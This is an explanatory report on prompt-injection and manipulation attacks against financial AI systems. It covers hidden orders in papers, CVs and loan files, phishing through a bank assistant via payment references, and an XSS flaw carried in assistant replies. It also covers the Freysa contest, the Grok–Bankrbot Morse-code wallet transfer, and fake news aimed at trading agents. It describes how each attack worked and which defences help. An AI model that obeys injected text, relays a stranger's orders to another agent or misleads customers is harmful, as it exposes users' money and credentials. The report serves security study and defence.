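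Larger models resisted the single sentence better. The researchers then wrote a longer text in which they posed as the conference's organisers, claimed that the paper had won awards, and demanded a high score. Like Snyk's white paragraph, it combined false claims with an order and an appeal to authority. The researchers also adapted the attack to CV screening, to get an applicant declared qualified.

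| Model and task | No attack | One-sentence order | Order with false claims and borrowed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paper review | 2% | 48% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1, paper review | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, CV screening | 5% | 12% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1, CV screening | 5% | 18% | 98% |

The results were most striking for CVs, where GPT-4.1 usually ignored a bare order but almost always followed the longer text. The false claims may not be the only cause, since the longer text also repeated the order several times and included a threat that any other review would be invalid. The attack still works on recent models such as GPT-5.6, where the attacker's goal was met in 61% of cases on average across four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack.

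Some defences weaken as documents get longer. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. Attacks never succeeded when the model read only a paper's abstract, but succeeded 78% of the time when it read the full paper. Loan files are similar in length to these papers, so a lender that receives six months of bank statements from each applicant would learn little from a supplier's test on short messages.

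The comparison with lending is limited because a paper's rating is an opinion, like "Excellent", that no outside record can confirm. The results therefore apply most directly to a lender that asks a model for a verdict, and less to one that asks for a salary and checks it. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks. Financial firms keep their data and systems private, which makes more realistic tests difficult.

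### Converting every submission to a standard form

Public agencies that award research grants have the same problem as lenders, because applicants write their own proposals. Bicakci (2026) proposes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that an agency convert each proposal to a standard form before a model scores it.

The agency first records a hash of the original file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Software then reads everything in the file, including comments, metadata, revision history and hidden layers, and keeps only the section divisions and the text a person could read. It removes invisible characters and searches for phrases that look like instructions to a scoring model. The agency records a second hash for the converted text and keeps a report of anything suspicious.

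The model then scores the converted text on protected hardware, which signs a record of the model, scoring rules, text and result. A human panel makes the final decision. An auditor can later confirm that the agency used the approved model and did not drop part of a proposal. Applicants never see the scoring rules.

For a loan application, the conversion would have the following effects.

| What the applicant adds | Effect of the conversion |
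|---|---|
| An order in a comment or in the file's metadata | The software removes it and can flag it |
| An order in white type | The software removes it if it can tell that the text is invisible |
| An order in ordinary black type | The order stays, although the phrase search may flag it |
| A false salary in ordinary black type | The salary stays, and nothing flags it |

White type is harder to remove than a comment because a PDF stores it in the same way as visible text. The software has to work out what the page looks like, and Murray's comparison with an image would be a suitable way to do this. A lender could go further and give the model only the text that OCR reads from an image of the page, but this can still let hidden text through. Murray found that his OCR program could read very slightly greyish white letters on a white background, which people can't see, so he had to blur faint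 areas of the page before running it.

Bicakci proposes a design but reports no experiments, and he acknowledges that no set of rules can cover every way of hiding an instruction. The phrase search uses a fixed list, so an applicant can evade it by wording the instruction differently. Keeping the scoring rules secret makes it harder to find out which wording works, but someone who submits many applications may still learn from the results.

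The conversion does not protect against false statements. If an applicant doubles the salary on a payslip, the converted text contains the false figure, and the signed record correctly shows that the model received that text unaltered. A loan officer who reads the same forged payslip has no better evidence than the model had, whereas a grant panel can at least judge a scientific argument on its merits.

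### Where firms draw the line between reading and deciding

Snyk's website let the model choose the credit rating, which most research on credit scoring does not do. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the best results on standard credit data come from gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, and lenders are reluctant to give up that accuracy. The paper instead considers using language models to explain the score in words. A model used this way can't change the score, but it can give the customer a fluent explanation that is wrong.

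*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage firms have begun to use language-model agents alongside human loan officers. Four of the paper's authors work at Tidalwave, a mortgage software company, so they know the business but also have an interest in it. On the paper's test of loan-processing questions, the best commercial model reached an F1 score of 80.8%, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. The models also showed bias when applicants had non-English names. The test contained no attacks, so a lender could expect these errors from honest files. They are a good reason to keep the loan officer, provided the officer looks at the documents as well as the agent's summary.

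Identity checks on new customers raise the same question. Martin Rehak is the chief executive of Resistant AI, which sells software that detects forged documents. In *Secure LLM-driven processes in financial onboarding*, he considers language models a perfect fit for reading documents and managing the workflow. He writes that his company uses the customer's documents and answers to decide whether claims about address, age, profession and source of income are true. Concluding that an applicant really earns the salary on a payslip takes judgement as well as extraction, and the loan often depends on that judgement.

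Rehak calls language models "inherently insecure". He says they accept documents as genuine, and so let forgeries through, and he wants other software to examine each file before the model relies on it. This software would look for hidden prompts, signs of editing and similarities to earlier forgeries. He offers no measurements, and his company sells products close to what he recommends. But his advice fits the evidence from the tests, since it treats hidden prompts and forged facts as separate problems.

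Rehak is less keen on having a person check every file, because that would cancel the savings from automation. He would rather have staff supervise the system and handle unusual cases, but a forged application may not look unusual. A model that handles each applicant separately can't detect that the same signature appeared on another customer's document a month earlier. Rehak expects a bank to notice hundreds of thousands of new customers overnight, but not a fraudster who has found a weakness and submits two applications a week for a year.

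## Bank assistants that read payment references

A stranger can get text to a bank's assistant by sending one of the bank's customers a few cents, which is easier than applying for a loan to get text to a lender's model. Bank transfers usually have a payment reference, where the sender writes a short message such as an invoice number or "rent for May". The bank delivers the message with the money and keeps it in the recipient's list of transactions.

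### How a stranger's message enters the context

Many banking apps now have an assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about the customer's own account. The Dutch bank bunq launched one called Finn in December 2023 to replace its app's search function. In an early example from CX Today, a trade publication about customer service, customers could ask Finn how much they spent on groceries in an average month. By bunq's own count, Finn now handles around 97% of customer support activity.

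To answer such a question, the bank's software fetches the relevant transactions, including their payment references, and adds them to the model's context. A stranger's sentence can therefore end up in the same sequence of tokens as the customer's question. If the sentence steers the answer, this is an indirect injection. The customer doesn't have to ask about the stranger's payment, since any question that makes the software fetch that part of the account history can trigger the injection. The sentence stays in the history, so it may take effect weeks after it arrived.

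The attacker needs a very small sum and the customer's account number, which many businesses print on their invoices. At €0.02 per transfer, sending a message to 10,000 customers would cost €200 plus any fees, although the bank might notice a burst of identical tiny payments.

Researchers knew of this route before anyone reported it at a bank. *IPIGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence for agents, includes an example in which a customer asks an agent to correct a subscription payment. The agent looks up recent transactions and finds one whose subject line contains an instruction, written as if by the customer, to send as much money as possible to another account. The agent replies that it will do this first.

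Other companies' assistants can read the same messages, so a bank that fixes its own assistant does not protect customers who use those. According to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security column, customers of more than 12,000 American financial institutions can connect their accounts to ChatGPT, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature.

### The false login request at bunq

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of this route on a working product. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that tested the assistant for bunq. Their case study is dated 29 April but became widely known on 10 June, when Vissers posted it on the forum Hacker News as *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026). The case study gives the amount as €0.02.

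The attack had four steps.

1. The attacker sent the customer €0.02, with a carefully worded message in the payment reference.
2. The customer opened the app and asked the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The bank's software fetched the transactions, including the attacker's, and passed them to the model.
4. The assistant told the customer to log in again, and presented this as a genuine request from the bank.

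This is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain someone's login details. People can often recognise a phishing email by its odd address or vague greeting. Here the request appeared in the bank's real app, and the assistant could add details of the customer's real transactions, which would make the request more convincing.

The assistant's injection filters caught a crude attack with high confidence but missed Blue41's message, because it contained none of the usual phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Vissers and Van hamme write that the message was made to blend in with transaction data and became dangerous only when the assistant used it to compose an answer. A filter that examines a reference by itself has little evidence to judge it by. Companies send tiny transfers for legitimate reasons, such as confirming that an account exists,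 so a reference about verification isn't suspicious in itself. A filter strict enough to stop every attack of this kind would also stop some legitimate messages.

Some readers on Hacker News doubted that the attack mattered much. One said that the customer would have to receive money from a stranger with a strange description, ask the assistant about it and then click a link. Another thought that customers would be suspicious of the penny and that the bank could trace whoever sent it. Vissers conceded that the flaw was "not a one-click account takeover", but replied that any ordinary question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions was enough. Tracing the sender would help less if the fraudster paid from a stolen account.

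Blue41 tested the assistant and not its users, so it is unknown how many customers would follow the link. The attack may well succeed more often than it would by email. The European Banking Authority tells consumers in its leaflet *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026) that reliable companies never ask for passwords or security codes by email, text message, social media or telephone. Customers who know that rule may still trust a request inside the app, where they normally log in. In bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, a survey the bank commissioned or ran to promote its own assistant, 66% of respondents said they trusted their bank's AI tools more than general ones.

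The Association of German Banks warns about assistants in *Prompt Injection*, by Dang. It advises users to verify any login prompt in an AI's response before following it, and to type a website's official address instead of using a link. This works well against a general chatbot that recommends a fake site. It is harder to apply in a bank's app, because customers usually verify a suspicious message from their bank by opening the app.

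### What bunq fixed and what Blue41 sells

Vissers and Van hamme say they discussed several remedies with bunq. The bank could keep unnecessary payment references out of the assistant's context, mark data more clearly as data, restrict the links the assistant could show, and watch for unusual answers. They and bunq then confirmed that the measures the bank had put in place resolved the problem.

They do not say which measures these were, and Simon Willison complained in the Hacker News discussion that the article left out the fix. If bunq only trained a filter to recognise this message, a reworded one might work. If the app now blocks links to any site other than the bank's own, no wording can produce a working link to a fake login page, because the check on the address is deterministic. Even then, the assistant could show a false warning in plain text, with a telephone number to call.

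On 11 June, readers found that the case study's address led to Blue41's home page. A later version on Blue41's website is nearly identical but calls the bank "a leading European bank". Neither company seems to have explained the change publicly.

Blue41 argues in its case study that filters are not enough and that banks need to monitor their assistants. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring software, which learns what data and tools each assistant normally uses and what its answers normally look like, and raises an alarm when the assistant departs from that pattern. Such software could plausibly have caught this attack, since an answer with a link to an unknown site would be unusual. But Blue41 doesn't report testing this, and an alarm raised after the answer appeared would have been too late to protect the first customer.

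The evidence for the flaw itself is better. Blue41 named its client and said that the two had checked the repair together, which it is unlikely to have invented about a bank with more than 20 million customers. But the case study describes one successful demonstration without giving the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. The case study also doesn't name the model. According to a January 2026 article by Amazon's cloud division, cited by CX Today, Finn used Anthropic's Claude models.

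### Code in the reply at Positive Security's bank

*Banking AI XSS*, published by the security firm Positive Security on 10 August 2026, describes an assistant's reply that, unlike the one in the bunq test, could do harm even if the customer did not believe it. The firm found the flaw while trying out the new assistant at its business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up customer data and perform actions, such as adding a payee.

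The flaw was in how the bank's website displayed the assistant's replies. Web pages are written in HTML, in which certain characters, such as angle brackets, mark the start of a command. A website that displays someone else's text therefore has to encode these characters, replacing them with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. Otherwise, the text can contain commands, including program code that the browser runs as part of the bank's page. Web developers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS, and have known how to prevent it for many years.

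The tester first asked the assistant to add a payee called "foobar", and then one whose name contained the HTML tag for an image. The second reply showed a broken image, so the browser had treated the name as HTML. A safeguard blocked the best-known way of attaching code to an image, but a less common way worked. The tester had code running in the bank's page within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot.

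A longer version of the payee's name made the browser fetch a program from a server outside the bank. The program then sent requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. In the demonstration, it only looked up the customer's email address and sent it to the outside server. A website can use a content security policy to limit where browsers may load code from, but this bank had no policy that blocked any of these steps.

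Before the repair, only some of the assistant's replies contained encoded characters. The tester found that starting with a simple image made the rest more likely to get through unencoded. This suggests that the encoding depended partly on which tokens the model happened to produce, although ordinary code should have encoded every reply.

The weakness also occurs outside banking. ctsd's *ChatGPT-Sharelinks als XSS-Angriffsvehikel* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers use a crafted link to a shared ChatGPT conversation to run code in a logged-in user's browser and read that user's other conversations.

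### Why the limits on payment references did not help

Up to this point, the tester had typed everything into their own chat. A real attacker would have to persuade customers to paste strange text into theirs, so Positive Security looked for ways to deliver the code from outside.

One was a PDF invoice with the code in white type, the method Snyk had used on its invented bank. The customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee named in it. The PDF also contained a request, worded as a polite explanation, to show the payee's unusual name in full for verification. Like the text that got through at bunq, this request looked like ordinary business, and it passed the bank's safeguards. A direct order to the assistant to include the full name was more likely to trigger them.

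The other way was the payment reference. SEPA, the system for euro transfers within Europe, limits a reference to 140 characters and allows only a restricted set of them, which excludes angle brackets. Some banks accept a larger set, but the special characters are encoded along the way. An attacker would be very unlikely to get working HTML through these rules on a conventional website, which displays a reference as it arrived.

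A language model can undo this protection. Positive Security described the forbidden characters using permitted ones and asked the model to convert the descriptions back. The references therefore passed through the payment system without breaking the rules, and the forbidden characters first appeared in the assistant's reply. The restrictions did not cover that reply, and the bank had no reliable check on it before it reached the browser.

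The length limit failed for a similar reason. The text was too long for one reference, so Positive Security split it between two one-cent transfers and asked the model to join the parts. The assistant reads many transactions at once, so a limit on each reference does not limit the total text an attacker can put into its context. Two months earlier, a reader of tvissers's post had suggested spreading a message over several transfers. The attack on bunq needed only one, since its message was 132 characters long by another reader's count.

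The demonstration with transfers was incomplete because Positive Security was using its real company account and did not want to send many suspicious payments or trigger many refusals from the assistant. In its video, the user's question to the assistant therefore repeats some of the instructions. The three demonstrations relied on the user to different degrees.

| Demonstration | Where the code came from | What the user typed |
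|---|---|---|
| Payee's name | The user's own message | Everything, including the code |
| Invoice | White text in the PDF | An ordinary request to add the payee |
| Bank transfer | Two payment references | A question about transactions, with some of the attacker's instructions repeated |

According to Positive Security's summary, a customer can trigger the attack by asking for this month's transactions. The video shows that the references can carry the code into the context and that the model can restore it, but not that the references alone would make the model do so. The invoice shows that this assistant could follow a stranger's instructions without help from the user, and bunq's assistant followed a reference after a routine question. Together these make the claim likely, but the success rate could still be low, and the article gives no rate for any of the three demonstrations.

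### Two days from report to repair

Positive Security reported the flaw to its bank on 13 July 2026. Having heard nothing, it wrote again on 15 July at 13:57, and the bank acknowledged the report nine minutes later. At 16:34 the bank said that the issue should be fixed. In a quick retest at 17:15, the assistant's replies now seemed always to be encoded.

The bank first classified the flaw as one that affected only the user's own session and could not harm other customers. That was true of code that a user types into their own chat, but the assistant also displays text from invoices and payments, which other people write. The bank corrected its assessment only after Positive Security explained this.

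The repair was quick because XSS has a known remedy that does not depend on the model. Ordinary code encodes every reply, so the browser displays the attacker's commands as text instead of running them. But encoding does not stop a stranger's payment reference from influencing the reply. An assistant with encoded replies could still tell a customer to log in again at a false address, as bunq's did. Keeping references out of the context would prevent both attacks, although the assistant could then no longer answer some questions about what payments were for.

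Positive Security also noticed two possible targets that it did not test. The bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human support employee. If the employee's software displayed the reply in the same unsafe way, the code might have run with the employee's access, which could extend to other customers' accounts. The bank also advertised AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. These agents might have detected the strange references, or been steered by them too.

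Positive Security sells security testing, so it gains from publicity about such flaws. The bank is unnamed, so outsiders cannot confirm the account with it. However, the article shows each step in enough detail for a specialist to judge it, and states where the transfer in the video needed the user's help.

### Stolen credentials and a stolen session

In the attack on bunq's assistant, the attacker obtains only what the customer is persuaded to type, so a customer who ignores the request loses nothing. If the customer enters a password, multi-factor authentication (MFA) may still protect the account, as it did for many Instagram users, because the attacker also needs the second proof of identity.

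An older fraud against a bunq customer, which did not involve an AI assistant, shows how this can happen. Security.NL's *Bunq moet slachtoffer van bankhelpdeskfraude 35.000 euro vergoeden* reports that in late 2023 the customer followed a link in an email and entered her bank details on a fake website. That evening a man who claimed to work for bunq phoned her and got her security code. He used it to connect his own device to her account, turn her savings account into a payment account, raise the daily limits and move €50,000 out. A fake login request in the app could replace the email in such a fraud, but the thief would still have to get the security code and move the money.

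The attack on Positive Security's bank does not need the customer's password, because the attacker's code acts within a session the customer has already logged in to. The customer only has to use the assistant. The code can then read whatever the bank shows a logged-in customer, which for a business may include its suppliers, salaries and balances. Positive Security writes that MFA was the only additional barrier to emptying the account. It did not try to make a payment, so it is unclear which actions at this bank required a second factor.

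MFA is a weaker barrier when the attacker controls the page where the customer enters the code. IBM's *The invisible thief* analyses a malicious browser extension that worked inside the logged-in sessions of Australian bank customers. The extension captured one-time codes as customers typed them and altered the balances and transactions on the screen so the account looked normal. Code injected through a single assistant reply has less lasting access, because it normally disappears when the customer closes the page. But while the page is open, it could display a false request for a one-time code, which would look exactly like the bank's own because it would be part of the bank's page.

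How well MFA protects the money therefore depends on what the customer sees when approving a payment. An attacker can capture a code typed into the web page and use it for a different payment, unless the bank has tied the code to one payee and amount. If the customer approves the payment on a separate phone that shows the payee and amount, they may notice that the payee is a stranger, because malware in the browser can't change what the phone shows.

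## Crypto wallets controlled by chatbots

When a phone shows the payee and the amount, a bank customer has a last chance to stop a fraudulent payment. Some cryptocurrency services leave out this step, and a chatbot transfers the money as soon as it accepts an order. Cryptocurrencies exist as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. The owner's wallet contains a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature. If a chatbot can get transfers signed, someone who manipulates it can spend the money without seeing the key.

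### A contest to win a model's money

In November 2024, the developers of a chatbot called Freysa turned this weakness into a public game. Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and anyone could pay to send it a message. The developers had instructed it never to release the money.

According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before. The pot received 70% of the fees. In total, 195 players made 482 attempts. One player posed as a security auditor, and another appealed to trust between people and machines. The pot had grown to $47,316.05 when a player called p0pular.eth won it.

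Freysa released the pot by calling a function named "approveTransfer". As The Decoder describes it, the winner claimed to have administrator access, stopped the model from giving security warnings, and redefined the function as the one for incoming payments. The winner then announced a $100 donation, and Freysa called the function to accept it, which paid out the pot.

Under the winner's new definition, Freysa was receiving money, so its rule against sending money did not apply. Freysa had resisted 481 of 482 attempts, or 99.8%, but lost all its money on the last one. That message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, so an attempt at that price was worth making if it had about a 1% chance of success. The rising fee made repeated attempts expensive, but it also increased the prize.

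### From Morse code to a transfer

The thefts of May 2026 involved a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people who tag it in public posts on X. Grok had the wallet because Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading service, automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, carries out orders written in ordinary language, including orders posted on X. On 4 May, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency also known as DebtReliefBot, from Grok's wallet to another address.

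CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and an article on the website Attack of the Fanboy describe roughly the same sequence of events.

1. Grok's wallet contained a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital token that works as a membership card. It gave the wallet wider powers to make transfers through Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot.
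3. Grok posted the translation, an order to send the tokens, in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

Attack of the Fanboy and CryptoSlate differ on how the membership token got into Grok's wallet. Attack of the Fanboy writes that the attacker sent it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* repeats this as a reported claim. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker identified the token in the wallet before the theft. The blockchain should show who sent the token and when, but neither outlet cites that record.

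The purpose of the Morse code is also uncertain. Attack of the Fanboy says it was a way to get past filters that might have blocked an open request for money. This is plausible, but the original post is gone and nobody has shown that plain English would have failed. The attacker did need the order to appear under Grok's name, because an order from the attacker's own account would have applied to the attacker's wallet. Asking for a translation is a simple way to make a chatbot write a sentence that someone else has chosen.

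The widely reported $200,000 is the top of an estimated range. CryptoSlate valued the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, gives $150,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. By CryptoSlate's estimate, the remaining 20% was worth between $31,000 and $40,000.

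0xDeployer also said publicly that the gap arose when the developers rewrote Bankrbot without carrying over a block that made it ignore all replies from Grok. They had added the block because they foresaw that one model could pass injected orders to another. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

### The 14 wallets

Two weeks later, Bankr halted transactions after receiving reports of further thefts, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to reimburse all losses. The evidence that these thefts had the same cause as the Grok theft is weak, although press reports in the following days often treated them as a repeat of it.

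| | Transfer of 4 May | Thefts announced on 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets affected | Grok's | 14 |
| Reported loss | 3 billion DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000 | At least $170,000, with no confirmed total |
| Recovery | 80% returned, according to a Bankr developer | Bankr promised full reimbursement |
| Cause | Bankrbot obeyed an order in Grok's reply | Not established |

The figure of $170,000 comes from The Merkle (2026). Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker. Those addresses may also contain money from elsewhere, so the $440,000 does not measure Bankr's losses.

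The press also cites the researcher Yu Xian for the cause, an abuse of trust between Grok and Bankrbot, but his post of 20 May, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes that explanation to a reply from Bankrbot. A chatbot's account of a theft is poor evidence, since it may repeat what people had written about the earlier theft. The Merkle also says that the attacker used encoded messages such as Morse code, but gives no source.

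Some details point to another cause. An order in Grok's name could empty Grok's own wallet, but to empty 14 wallets this way, the attacker would have needed Bankrbot to accept Grok's orders for accounts that did not belong to Grok. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost his Ether but kept his other tokens, and he saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist infers that the thief had obtained private keys. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware. That advice would fit a theft of keys, but Bankr might also have given it as a precaution before it knew the cause.

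### An order and a permission from the wrong people

The transfer of 4 May is therefore clearer evidence about trust between models. Bankrbot identified a wallet's owner by the X account that posted the order. This is reasonable evidence for a person's account, because posting normally requires a login. But Grok replies publicly to anyone who tags it. 0xDeployer said that Grok's wallet was controlled by whoever controlled its X account, not by Bankr or xAI staff. In practice, anyone who could get Grok to post an order had some of that control.

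Checking the sender would not have helped, because the order did come from Grok's account. Bankrbot needed evidence that someone with a right to the tokens wanted to send them, such as the signed authorisations that payment companies are developing for agents. Meta's recovery chatbot had a similar fault, since its one-time code proved only that the attacker could read their own email.

Like that chatbot, Grok was a confused deputy. It may not have broken any instruction, because translating Morse code is an ordinary request.

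The membership token creates a separate problem because anyone can send a token to a public wallet address without the recipient's consent. If holding the token is enough to expand a wallet's powers, a stranger can give an agent new permissions by sending it one. A human member who receives the token still decides what to pay, but no person made that decision for Grok. The rule is unsafe even if CryptoSlate is right that Grok's wallet already held the token. Bankr could fix it by activating new powers only after the account's owner accepts them, and CryptoSlate likewise recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities.

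Outsiders can also change what a permission covers after someone has approved it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, studied this in software tools that agents load from other suppliers. They simulated a tool that changed after it was approved. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a hash of the tool's description that the software checked at every call.

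### Why tests of each system would have missed the fault

Grok, Bankrbot and the membership scheme each worked as intended, but together they let a stranger spend Grok's tokens. Separate tests would have shown that Grok translated Morse code correctly, that Bankrbot carried out transfer orders posted from accounts with Bankr wallets, and that members received their extra functions.

To find this fault, a tester has to start with no rights over the wallet and look for any series of steps that ends in a transfer. The test has to cover both chatbots and the rules that connect them, and it has to be repeated whenever either company changes its software, because a safeguard in one company's software may exist only to limit what the other's can do. Bankr's old block on Grok was such a safeguard, and a routine test that sent an order through Grok would have shown that the rewrite had removed it.

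Wang and colleagues built an offline version of the Morse-code relay and a control version that lacked the suspected cause. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did not make the transfer, but the small, older Llama-3.1-8B did. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make this mistake.

For a wallet's owner, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers ran each model only a few times, and when a replication produced no harm, they put the upper limit on the true rate of harm at 11% to 20%. They also used stand-ins for Grok and Bankrbot, whose exact instructions are unknown.

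Other failures between agents are still common. Wang and colleagues replicated nine incidents involving several agents, and in seven the suspected cause clearly increased harm in current models. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna disclosed account balances in 20 of 30 runs, compared with none of 60 control runs. A filter searched outgoing messages for balances, but an attacker could evade it by asking for the figures in an attachment, which, like the Morse code, carried the same content in another form.

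*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which tests a system that checks transactions before a wallet signs them, also found that newer models resist most attacks but not all. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each carried out ten tasks with a test wallet, and six of the tasks contained indirect injections. Both models ignored a fake invoice but proposed a deposit to a fraudulent bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains. An allowlist, which permits payments only to approved recipients, blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, a language model acting as a judge allowed the deposit. Each model ran each task only once, and the use of a test network was not hidden from the models, which may have made them more careful.

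### When nobody can reverse the payment

A bank can hold a suspicious payment before it leaves, or ask the receiving bank to return it afterwards. Such requests often fail, particularly once the fraudster has moved the money, but the customer may still have a claim against the bank. In the older fraud at bunq, a caller stole €50,000 and the bank had to compensate its customer for €35,000.

No bank guarantees a blockchain transfer. CryptoSlate notes that once a wallet has signed and sent one, recovering the funds depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. In the theft from Grok's wallet, Attack of the Fanboy reports that the attacker sold the tokens on the open market once the transfer had cleared. Most of the funds were returned, but this depended on coordination after the theft.

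An alert an hour after a bank transfer may still save some of the money, but an alert after a blockchain transfer mainly helps protect other wallets. Effective checks therefore have to happen before the transaction is signed. Bankr's software stood between the chat and the blockchain, so it could have held a large order for confirmation.

Bankr's documentation describes optional protections, including a read-only mode and lists of permitted recipients, and account owners can stop Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. But these settings are of little use for a wallet that Bankr created automatically for a chatbot, since perhaps nobody at xAI ever looked at them. A low default limit on transfers would have protected Grok's wallet regardless of how the attacker worded the order.

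Limits also help when there is no attacker. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that confused the units and sent a stranger about $441,000 in tokens instead of 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency. Any argument for letting an agent control a wallet should therefore include caps and delays.

If a transfer can't be reversed, the owner can only hope for compensation. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They propose that an agent's provider deposit money to back specific promises, such as never paying more than a set amount or never paying anyone outside an approved list. Software would record the agent's actions, and a user who found a broken promise could file a claim. If an independent verifier confirmed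 the breach from the record, a program on the blockchain would pay the user a fixed sum.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and actions in a more structured form. Both versions raised false alarms on about 7% of clean runs. The fixed payment might also be much smaller than the loss. For a wallet like Grok's, where the user who gave the order was the thief, the provider would first have to decide who may claim the payment.

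## Trading systems that act on news and social posts

The thief who emptied Grok's wallet had to get an order posted in Grok's name. A trading agent is vulnerable in a different way, because its job is to act on what strangers publish. It may follow all its instructions and still sell a company's shares because of a believable false report.

### From a public post to an order

A text-driven trading system collects headlines, press releases and social media posts about a company. A language model reads them alongside recent share prices and judges what has happened and whether it is good or bad for the company. The model chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. Software then sends any order to a broker. Some designs split this work among several models that act as analysts, a risk manager and a trader.

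An outsider needs only a public account to add text to the news and posts that a trading system collects. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can post on sites such as X, Reddit or an investor forum, but knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. Such an attacker can profit by selling borrowed shares before posting, known as short selling, and buying them back at a lower price after the agents have sold theirs.

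Customers of the broker Robinhood can already connect AI agents to their accounts. The company had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, as Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

False news has long moved markets. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency Litecoin rose by about 30% in 2021 on a false announcement of a partnership with Walmart, before the retailer denied it. By 2022, researchers had shown that small changes to tweets could mislead models that predict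 share prices. *Fake News, Real Crashes* summarises a more recent study in which Rizvani and co-authors altered one day of headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, which lowered a test system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

### Why the attacker needs no instruction

Most attacks in the earlier cases contained a request or an order. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compares such orders with false market information, using an agent that traded 15 American stocks and ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model. False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while texts that tried to override its instructions did so in 14%. The 14% rises to about 16% without the texts that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have.

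Two short reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. One said the chief executive had been arrested, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The agent has to consider a report of an arrest. Like a false salary on a payslip, such a report contains no instruction for a filter to find.

A lender has time to check an applicant's salary, but a trader who waits to confirm news of an arrest may find that the price has already moved. This gives designers of trading systems a commercial reason to leave out the check.

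The agent also relied heavily on style. When the researchers removed a named source or a "breaking news" label from a successful report, the report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Blocking reports with those features would not help much, because real news has them too.

These results come from a narrow test. The researchers tested the agent on only two trading days and counted any change in its decision as a success, including a cancelled purchase. But in the part of the test that imitated real types of event, 87% of the successful attacks produced the trade the attacker wanted, so the changes were mostly not random.

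### The missing controls in 15 published designs

Wang and Saxena, who also wrote *Fake News, Real Crashes*, examined 15 trading designs from academic papers, including FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent and the widely used TradingAgents. They rated each design from its paper and then inspected the code of the seven with an official release, but they did not attack any of them. For attacks through information, they assumed that the attacker could forge, delay or alter news and data sources but could not reach the agent's instructions or model.

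Fourteen of the designs read news. No paper describes a system that both records where a report came from and requires a second source before acting on it. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model, which can be slow. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach one decision in the researchers' own runs.

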